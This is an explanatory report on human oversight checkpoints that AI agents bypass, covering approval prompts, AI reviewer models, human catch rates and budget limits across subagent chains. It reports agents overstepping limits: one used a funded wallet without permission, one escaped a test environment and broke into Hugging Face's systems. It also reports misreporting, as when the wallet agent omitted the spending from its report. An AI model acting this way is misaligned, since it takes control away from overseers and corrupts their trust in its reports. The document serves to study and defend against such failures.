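# Human oversight checkpoints lost to AI agents, and proposals to restore them

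## What a checkpoint does and what changes when an agent does the task

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no step-by-step direction. People and companies use agents to write software, answer customers, make bookings and buy things. Many of these tasks used to include points where a second party had to act before the work could continue, such as when a bank approved a card or a manager signed a form. When an agent does the task, some of those points disappear, some move to an earlier or later stage, and some remain because a company or government chose to keep them.

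*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The agent acts mostly through tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as a search, a database query or a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes "computer use" agents, which can do whatever a person could do with a computer and browser. Such an agent can use a website meant for human visitors unless the site's owner blocks it.

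The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that commercial coding agents used subagents, but that subagents were rare elsewhere in industry.

In an invented example, a bakery owner asks an agent to build and advertise an online ordering site, and to spend at most $500 in the first month. The owner is the principal. The agent's request to a hosting company for a price list is a tool call. If the agent starts a second agent to write the advertisements, the second agent is a subagent.

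Lawyers already distinguish between express and implied authority in such instructions. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that authority can be express, like an order for two concert tickets at up to $400 each, or implied, which leaves the agent some discretion in completing the task. The bakery's $500 ceiling is express. Nearly everything else (which host, whose terms, what the adverts promise) rests on implied authority. When the guide appeared, courts had yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems.

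### The four functions

A checkpoint is a step in a task where a person or organisation other than the agent must act, or can refuse, before the task continues. A card payment is one example, because the bank can decline it. IMDA uses the word more narrowly, for points that require human approval, such as before an irreversible action.

A checkpoint can identify who is acting, authorise the act, allow a pause or refusal, and leave a record. A manager's signature on a purchase order does all four. The order carries the buyer's name, the signature gives permission, the manager can hold the form until somebody answers a question, and the paper goes into a file. Many steps do less; a receipt, for example, records a purchase but cannot stop it. A CAPTCHA on a website may hold up a program without revealing who sent it.

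Attorneys at Sheppard Mullin who advise merchants have a similar list, which the trade publication PYMNTS summarised. They want someone to verify that an agent belongs to a real user and that it may make this purchase at this price. They also want auditable records of what the agent had permission to do and what it did. They suggest a puzzle to confirm that a human is present when terms are agreed to, which would restore the pause.

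DeBardeleben argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. An incident at OpenAI on June 26, 2026 illustrates the point. An internal research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees to test it on Sepolia, a practice network for Ethereum. It failed to get free tokens and used a funded wallet without permission, as Grigera Naón reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). The tokens had little real value, but the agent also left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026). Because an agent can leave things out of its account of its own work, a ledger kept by someone else is a better record.

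### Designed and accidental checkpoints

Some checkpoints exist to provide oversight. A company may require a manager's signature above a certain sum so that one employee can't commit that much money alone. Other steps had a different purpose and provided oversight as a side effect. A sign-up form creates a customer record, and a checkout page completes a sale. Typing speed limits how many accounts one person can open in an afternoon, though nobody designed it as a limit.

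*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) draws nearly the same distinction in privacy law. An explicit structural constraint is a barrier that someone built to control conduct, such as a fence around land. A latent one is a difficulty that comes from the state of technology. For example, people long kept some anonymity because gathering scattered facts about them took so much work. Latent constraints can fail suddenly when a new technology reduces the difficulty, and policymakers may not notice because no statute named the interest it protected. Surden's remedy is to ask, as a thought experiment, whether society was relying on the barrier in place of a law and, if so, whether it now wants the law.

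The same essay also argues that not every lost barrier is worth regretting, because latent constraints stop harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. Hours of form-filling probably slowed down fraudsters but also kept some honest shopkeepers offline. A rule that replaces such a barrier can be narrower.

In business software the two kinds are mixed together. *The Gatekeeper is leaving*, an article from the accounting firm PwC (Stone, Pledger and Heiken, 2026), says that companies put many deliberate controls, including approval routing and validation rules, into the screens that employees used and left them out of the database underneath. Companies mostly did not intend these controls to depend on a person using a screen. In May 2026 the software company Salesforce announced that other programs could reach every capability of its platform without the screens. An agent that connects this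 way bypasses any control that exists only on the screen.

### The bakery's site, then and now

About ten years ago the bakery owner would have gone through seven steps, some in an evening and some over weeks.

| Step | The owner, about 2016 | Functions served | An agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a host | Compares prices and reviews | Pause | Compares offers in seconds, or picks a host that it can reach by tool call |
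| Sign up | Types a name, address and password into a form | Identify, record, refuse (the host can turn the owner away) | Fills in the form through a browser, or creates an account automatically |
| Verify an email address | Opens the mailbox and clicks a link | Identify (weakly), pause | Follows the link itself, if it has access to a mailbox |
| Enter a card | Copies out the number and confirms the price | All four | Uses a stored card, or a mandate (a digitally signed statement of what it may buy) |
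| Accept terms | Ticks a box | Authorise, record | Ticks the box, perhaps without asking |
| Hire a designer | Explains the job, agrees a price, looks at drafts | All four | Writes the site, or starts a subagent to do it |
| Buy advertising | Opens an account, sets a budget, waits for the platform to review the advert | All four | Places the advert by tool call; the platform can still review it |

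In 2016 some of these steps were checkpoints only in a loose sense. The owner was both the principal and the person doing the work, so nobody else had to agree to the choice of host. If the owner kept doing these steps while an agent did the rest, they would become real checkpoints on the agent. The owner used to pay attention to each step because they were doing it themselves. Once the agent does the work, somebody has to decide which steps should still involve the owner, for instance by having the agent show an approval prompt before it pays.

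Of the steps in an online purchase, entering card details provided the most checks. The bank already knew the cardholder, typing the number showed some intent to buy, the bank could decline the payment, and the statement kept a record. Startups Magazine describes agent purchases in which the shopper says "buy" in the agent's interface and the agent fills in the retailer's form. The shopper never sees the merchant's page, and the merchant receives the card details as if a person had typed them, usually without knowing that an AI was involved. The bank can still decline the payment. A commentary in Asia Times says one-tap purchases in ChatGPT also remove the friction that made buyers pause and compare.

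When an agent handles a checkout, the moment its owner accepts the terms is harder to identify. A legal commentary on Mondaq observes that an ordinary checkout combines looking at the product, seeing the terms, clicking and getting a confirmation into one recognisable event. With an agent, the owner's permission may come days or weeks before the click. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), an article by the law firm Cripps, points out that agents usually have to accept a provider's terms to finish such tasks and may not ask the owner first. Few people read the terms anyway, so the practical loss is probably small until a dispute arises and someone needs to show what the owner agreed to.

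Hiring a designer is the step that disappears entirely, and few owners would have thought of it as a safeguard. Yet a designer could ask why the site had no allergen list, or refuse to copy a competitor's pages, and would remember who had ordered what. A subagent might raise the same objections, but it has no livelihood or reputation to lose. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. Engineers can retrain or shut down a model after a bad action, but the consequences fall on people and organisations, not on the component that selected the action. The advertising platform remains as an intermediary, a company that the agent must go through to act and that can still refuse.

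### Why the loss could matter for severe harm

A bakery website that goes $200 over budget is a nuisance. The larger concern is that an agent that makes a mistake, is misused by a criminal, or pursues the wrong goal can acquire money, computing power and services before anyone has a chance to refuse.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents with very different aims will all find resources useful, above all computing power, because more of it allows larger groups of agents, more reasoning steps and more memory. This dependence also provides a way to control agents, since they stop without computing power.

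A spending limit covers only part of this. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, construct a case in which a task may spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The order, payment and delivery are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential that reaches outside networks. A refund does not help if the credential still works afterwards. In a second case, the policy allows one worker, but an agent enrols four free workers under four names and spends nothing. The bakery's $500 ceiling likewise limits the bill but not what the agent can do with the accounts it has opened.

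Agents already make errors faster than people can catch them. An accounting agent at a financial company hit a corrupted entry and retried in a loop, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. No attacker was involved, as Churchill recounts in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), drawing on a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. Another agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours, according to Wiggers in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, and when spending is that fast, cloud billing lags about a day behind it. Even a person watching the agent work may not keep up, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

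The evidence on misuse includes an espionage campaign reported by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack 30 entities in September 2025. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, a handful of the attacks succeeded, and 80% to 90% of the operations ran without human intervention. An attacker who needs fewer helpers also faces fewer people who might refuse to help or tell others. Safeguards on the model can miss this kind of attack because individual steps, such as renting a server, are ordinary on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that refusals and content filters work best against a single harmful request and far less well when the harm emerges over a long sequence of actions.

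In July 2026, an agent went well beyond what its operators intended during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. It escaped the test environment through an unknown vulnerability and, while looking for solutions to the test, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no person had directed individually. DeBardeleben objects to saying the agent "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. The case is indirect evidence about lost checkpoints, because the agent broke through existing barriers rather than benefiting from the removal of a checkpoint such as a sign-up form. It still shows how much an agent can do before a person steps in.

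The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for something worse, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February it judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but warned that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described "mounting incidents" with agents. None of the incidents above involved an agent that assembled resources towards a catastrophe, so that part of the case rests on the argument about what resources make possible.

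### Steps that had weakened before agents

The comparison with 2016 overstates how much human oversight existed then. Automatic renewals and stored cards already let companies take money without anyone checking the payment. US law also already allowed for contracts between machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, recognises a contract between "electronic agents" even if no individual reviewed the terms, according to the lawyers' slides *Delegating to Machines*. The act does let a person get out of the contract if they had no chance to correct an error. Stone and colleagues report that, inside companies, direct connections between programs were bypassing approval chains before agents were introduced, and that auditors classified the results as "integration risks".

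The weakness is clearest in cloud services. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes setting a £5 budget alert, running a training job for about four hours overnight and waking to a bill of £11,550. No agent was involved. Tom's Hardware covered a case in which an attacker found a forgotten public service on a customer's Google Cloud account, and A$10,000 was charged to the customer's card before the budget alert arrived the next morning. Sometimes an agent spends the money and an older payment arrangement allows it. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered over dinner that a weekend coding session had cost $1,000, which the supplier had automatically charged to a card on auto-renew, as Lichtenberg reported in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (2026).

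Much of this predates agents, but agents can also make the first purchase. A renewal repeats a decision that a person once made about a known supplier and service, and someone had to open that account and enter the card. An agent can choose a new supplier, open an account and pay, then do the same with the next supplier, and a new account lets it do things it could not do before. The older failures also help show which checkpoints are worth restoring. An email alert at $500 would have given the bakery little protection in 2016. A limit that stops the payment would have helped then against a careless employee or a stolen password, and it would help against an agent now.

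## Human approval of individual actions

An approval prompt is the most direct way to keep a person involved in an agent's work. The agent proposes an action, and the software holds it until somebody answers. Anthropic's Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic made a second AI model the default reviewer. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has done the same for new users, and OpenAI offers a similar arrangement. The companies moved this checkpoint from people to AI models largely because they concluded that people had stopped reading the prompts.

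### From proposed action to logged result

Suppose the bakery's agent has finished the ordering site and is about to point the bakery's web address at it, replacing the old page. The agent writes a tool call containing the exact command, and the program around the model checks the call before running it.

Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Hooks, which are scripts written by the user or their company, run first and can block a call or pass it on. "Deny" and "ask" rules come next and apply even if a hook has allowed the call. If no rule settles the matter, the session's permission mode applies. In Manual mode, Anthropic says, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

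The owner now sees the command and options such as allowing it once, allowing it and similar commands from now on, or refusing. Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would permit, and it lets the owner attach a note, such as "not before Monday", to an approval or a refusal. If the owner approves, the command runs and its output goes back to the agent. If the owner refuses, the agent has to find another way or stop. When nobody is available to approve commands, as in a scheduled job, current versions of Claude Code start in Manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval, unless someone has arranged for its approval in advance.

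The last step is keeping a record of what the agent did. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves a transcript of each session on the user's machine by default, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. Few people seem to use such records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did.

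An approval prompt is useful only if it gives the user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The bakery owner has the same problem, because a one-line change to the web address's settings doesn't show that the shop's email also depends on them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed approval designs and found that most prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. Previews of changed text and summaries of a plan give the user more information, but products use them for file edits and plans, not for commands.

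### Settings that reduce the number of prompts

The oldest remedy for too many approval prompts is a list of actions that the agent may always take. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, removes many interruptions at little risk, but users often write much broader ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

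Approval for a whole session works like a temporary rule. Another setting lets the agent edit files in its project folder without asking and leaves the user to review the changes afterwards. Full automatic approval turns off nearly all prompts, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode. A user can also ask for a plan first and approve that instead of each step.

The newest option is to have a second model approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and actions covered by the user's narrower rules run without review. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, since the user can inspect them later. The second model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting subagents. It first makes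 a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and reasons through the case only if that judgement flags the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second pass cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second pass raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

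OpenAI combines its reviewer with a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer alternative, so only three cases reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may still refuse.

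Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption.

Of the four functions, a reviewing model can pause an action, refuse it and leave a record. The fourth, authorising the action, is harder because the model has to infer what the principal would have agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. "Get the site live by Friday" may or may not cover taking down the bakery's old page. An approval prompt would have put that question to the owner, the only person who can answer it.

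### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier engineering post. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most requests are for harmless commands, and a reviewer who read every word would approve nearly all of them too. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, though people probably also reject plans over matters of taste, which rarely arise with a single command.

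People's own accounts of how carefully they review agents' requests are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, as one interviewee's agent did when it asked to delete the whole C drive.

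Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, against 67% of the others, a difference well within chance. Of developers aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not cause carelessness, but warning campaigns look like a poor remedy. Developers who habitually inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets without close review.

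Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible for programmers, whose mistakes are often easy to undo. But interrupting requires someone at the screen, and it can't prevent an action that has already finished.

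When Anthropic collected these data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell slightly. Both figures are from before automatic review became the default. Anthropic now recommends automatic review for agents left to work for hours.

Agents also stop on their own. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it. Auto mode weakens this safeguard too, because Anthropic designed it to nudge the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

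### How much reviewers catch

Anthropic tested whether human approval prevents harm with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

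The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so the figures may be lower than they would be for a developer guarding a live database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Still, its data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

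People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and other everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these seven, and automated review let through roughly 46%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of consequence (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), and about 60% got through.

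The last result surprised Yan, who expected rules set calmly in advance to be stricter. But participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions were still made at the moment of action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group.

Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because the tasks differed. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were excessive, and the prompts described them in ordinary language. Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to real work. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends heavily on how many needless prompts surround the one that matters.

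Code review shows a similar drift over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against the explanation that agents had simply improved. In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell.

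### Failures that users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when people hand over a whole task. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a failure when the agent handled the work in a way its user didn't expect, but not when it simply lacked the skill. A language model, which they checked against human labels, found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure, and 6,623 failures in total across 23 categories. The researchers set the model to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures in the test sample.

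The most common complaint, at 15.4% of instances, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of instances and departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved, in 11.5%. They took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%, and asked when they should have carried on in 1.2%. People post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares don't measure how often each failure occurs.

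Mittal and colleagues showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users. Each person judged five categories of failure, which gave 14 to 17 ratings per category. Participants tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for severity, and needless asking scored 1.93. Nobody tested whether participants would actually spot these failures, but the ratings suggest that reviewers may be most likely to miss the most serious ones.

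People who had lived through a failure rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the damage was manageable or simply got used to it; the study can't separate the two. Memory was also unreliable. Only about half the participants described a specific, qualifying failure unprompted, though at least one participant found each category familiar after reading a scenario. An owner's impression that "nothing has gone wrong so far" is therefore a poor estimate of risk.

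Mittal and colleagues recommend changes at three stages. Before the task, the agent could preview the whole workflow in a dry run. While it works, the interface could group its actions under the user's goals, so that the user can correct the direction without approving or rejecting each step. Afterwards, screenshots or short replays would let the user check the result without relying on the agent's summary.

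### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a stop saves with what it costs. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. The stop is worth having if

p × d × L > c.

In an invented case with p = 0.001, L = $10,000 and c = $1, an unreviewed action carries an expected loss of $10. A reviewer who catches half of harmful actions (d = 0.5) saves $5 on average, and the review costs $1. If tiredness lowers d to 0.1, the review saves $1 and only breaks even. The table adds the catch rates that Anthropic measured.

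| Reviewer | d | Expected saving | Saving minus $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive (invented) | 0.5 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 0.17 | $1.70 | $0.70 |
| Tired (invented) | 0.1 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

With the same figures, the reviewing model's catch rate of 0.89 would save $8.90 per action, for a small amount of computing. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the model let through in Anthropic's trial, the testers stopped six, or about 5%. At that rate, adding a human check after the model would save about six cents per action, and it would be worth a dollar only for losses above roughly $175,000. That threshold depends on an invented p, but it shows why adding human review can be pointless for ordinary actions and still make sense for the few that could cause very large losses.

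The rule treats each prompt separately, although prompts affect one another. A needless prompt does more harm than c accounts for, because it also makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next harmful action. Removing prompts for harmless actions can therefore make the reviewer more likely to catch harmful actions in the prompts that remain.

The rule fails for very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost, $10, as the chance in the example. The bakery could survive losing $10,000 but not $10 million, so its owner should pay more than the rule suggests to avoid the larger loss. The estimate of p is also least reliable for events that have never happened.

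A related problem is that the formula leaves out the value of being able to find out more before an irreversible action. If the agent saves a copy of the old address settings, a mistake might take the bakery offline for an hour, so L is small. But if the agent deletes the only list of customers' standing orders, the loss cannot be undone even if the guess about p or L proves wrong. Stopping just before the deletion leaves a chance to check.

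It can also mislead when harm is hard to see. A low d makes the stop look worthless, and if Mittal and colleagues' participants are right, d is lowest for the most serious failures. Raising d would be better, for example by showing the effect of a command in plain words or by giving the reviewer more time. The person who bears c also may not bear L. If the agent exposes customers' addresses, most of the damage falls on the customers.

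Some harm arises only from several actions combined. In Zhu and Wang's case of the four free workers, each enrolment looks harmless by itself, so a person asked to approve each one would have little reason to refuse. A limit on the total number of enrolments would be more useful.

### The dispute over keeping a human in the loop

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people are inconsistent. CXM World's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) reports that he compares human reviewers to a nurse who jumps at every alarm on the first day but tunes most of them out within months. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance, in which a shortcut becomes accepted practice because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. Brandwine would replace routine approval with narrow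 permissions, automatic limits and a full record that ties each action to a responsible person. In his view, an engineer is still responsible if their agent writes a script that causes an outage.

Anthropic similarly argues to policymakers that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Some laws require human oversight regardless. Trębacz and colleagues go further and treat approval prompts as a security risk, because frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that permit almost anything.

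The evidence supports critics of per-action approval when prompts are routine. A person who catches 5% of dangerous commands provides very little protection, and the appearance of control may discourage better measures. The main contrary result, Yan's experiment, involved 18 well-explained actions, not hundreds of commands.

The case for having people approve rare, irreversible actions starts with vendors' own advice. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues found in tests that their automated reviewer could be misled, and warn that it isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intent. Human reviewers might not recognise such a model either, but they are less likely to make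 the same mistakes as the agent than a reviewer built by the same company, sometimes from the same model.

Users want agents to stop for approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues found that 56.1% would never grant an agent full administrator rights.

Both sides could accept a few well-chosen approval stops, but they still disagree about whether people would pay attention to them. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage when requests are infrequent and easy to understand. Approving a plan isn't enough on its own, because many complaints are about agents that later departed from the plan. The most useful experiment would be to plant a dangerous request among five prompts a week instead of fifty an hour, but nobody has run it yet.

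Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface in early 2026 were irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would produce few prompts. But a model made that classification. If a model also sorts actions in daily use, nobody will be asked to approve the irreversible ones it misses. A fixed list avoids this problem for actions the owner can name in advance. The bakery's list could include replacing the live site, deleting customer records and emailing every customer. The card network can enforce a separate limit on payments.

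## Passing authority from agents to subagents

Approval prompts are designed for one agent with one person watching it. When the bakery's agent starts other agents to do parts of the job, the owner's permission passes down a delegation chain, from the owner to the main agent to its subagents. The owner agreed to the handover to the main agent but may never learn of the later ones.

### How an agent starts a subagent

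Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a subagent in Claude Code as a separate run of a language model with its own instructions, tools and permissions. A user can request one by name, but according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, the program often starts them on its own. The main agent reads a short description of each type of subagent, chooses one, and writes the task for it. The subagent starts with a fresh conversation, so it depends heavily on how well the main agent described the task.

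A subagent also needs credentials for outside services, such as a login, an access token or a payment card. The main agent can share its own, or the software around it can issue ones with fewer permissions. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), after several handovers the subagent commonly calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs in but not the user. The bakery's hosting company would see a valid account but couldn't tell whether the request came from the owner, the main agent or a subagent two steps further down. Agent identifiers are meant to solve this problem.

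The subagent's searches, failed attempts and tool calls stay in its own conversation, and only its final message returns to the main agent, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. This is deliberate, because a subagent may read dozens of files to answer one question and the main agent works better without all that text. But the owner then receives the main agent's summary of what the subagents summarized. If the advertising subagent paid for the wrong campaign, cancelled it and left this out of its final message, neither the main agent nor the owner would learn of it from these summaries.

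When agents belong to different companies, contracts can also limit what each agent can see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers a chain in which agent A hires B and B hires C. A has no agreement with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. The paper suggests that B check C's work and send A a signed report on it, so that A monitors how well B supervises. A would still have to trust B's checking, so the paper proposes that a third party certify it.

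There can be too many agents for a person to follow. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence behind modern gene editing. Reading each agent's record for one minute would take a person almost 16 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on a similar unpublished finding, thought people had probably guided the search more than that. Checking this would require the records of the run, because the enzyme itself doesn't show how much people guided the search.

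### Dividing the $500

Suppose the bakery's main agent starts one subagent to build the site and another to run the advertising, and copies the owner's instruction to spend no more than $500 to both. Each subagent counts only its own spending, so together they can spend $1,000 while each stays within its limit. If the main agent also spends up to its own limit, the total could reach $1,500.

Longer chains make this worse. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, by default lets subagents start their own subagents, up to three levels deep. If every agent above the bottom level started two others and gave each the full $500, the 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 subagents could spend $7,000 in total.

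*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending, however carefully it counts. In its example, two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each correctly finds that its own spending is within the budget, but neither can see that the total is 12.

One solution is a shared counter that every purchase must go through. The counter has to check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. Otherwise two subagents can read a balance of $500 at the same moment, each decide that a $300 purchase fits, and spend $600. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran agents in parallel and found that they overspent in all 30 runs with an unsynchronised counter and in none with a properly locked one. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets, from public reports about 21 software projects. Because Khan searched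 specifically for overruns, these cases show that they recur across unrelated projects but not how common they are.

The other solution is to divide the budget, so that no agent needs to know what the others spend. At each step, an agent follows one rule:

amount kept + limits given to subagents ≤ limit received.

In the table, the advertising subagent starts a subagent of its own to make pictures.

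| Agent | Limit received | Passed on | Kept to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | $500 | $450 | $50 |
| Site subagent | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Advertising subagent | $250 | $60 | $190 |
| Picture subagent | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| **Total** | | | **$500** |

The advertising subagent gives up the $60 that it passes on, so the amounts kept can never add up to more than $500, however many subagents there are. Giving each subagent a fixed fraction of its parent's allowance doesn't cap the total in this way. By default, *EffGen* allows each subagent half as many steps as its parent, so three subagents could together take one and a half times the parent's allowance.

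Dividing the budget makes it less flexible. If the site costs $210, the site subagent cannot take the missing $10 from the advertising money. It has to ask the main agent, which can supply the $10 from the $50 it kept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which the main agent distributes an overall budget and each subagent has a cap.

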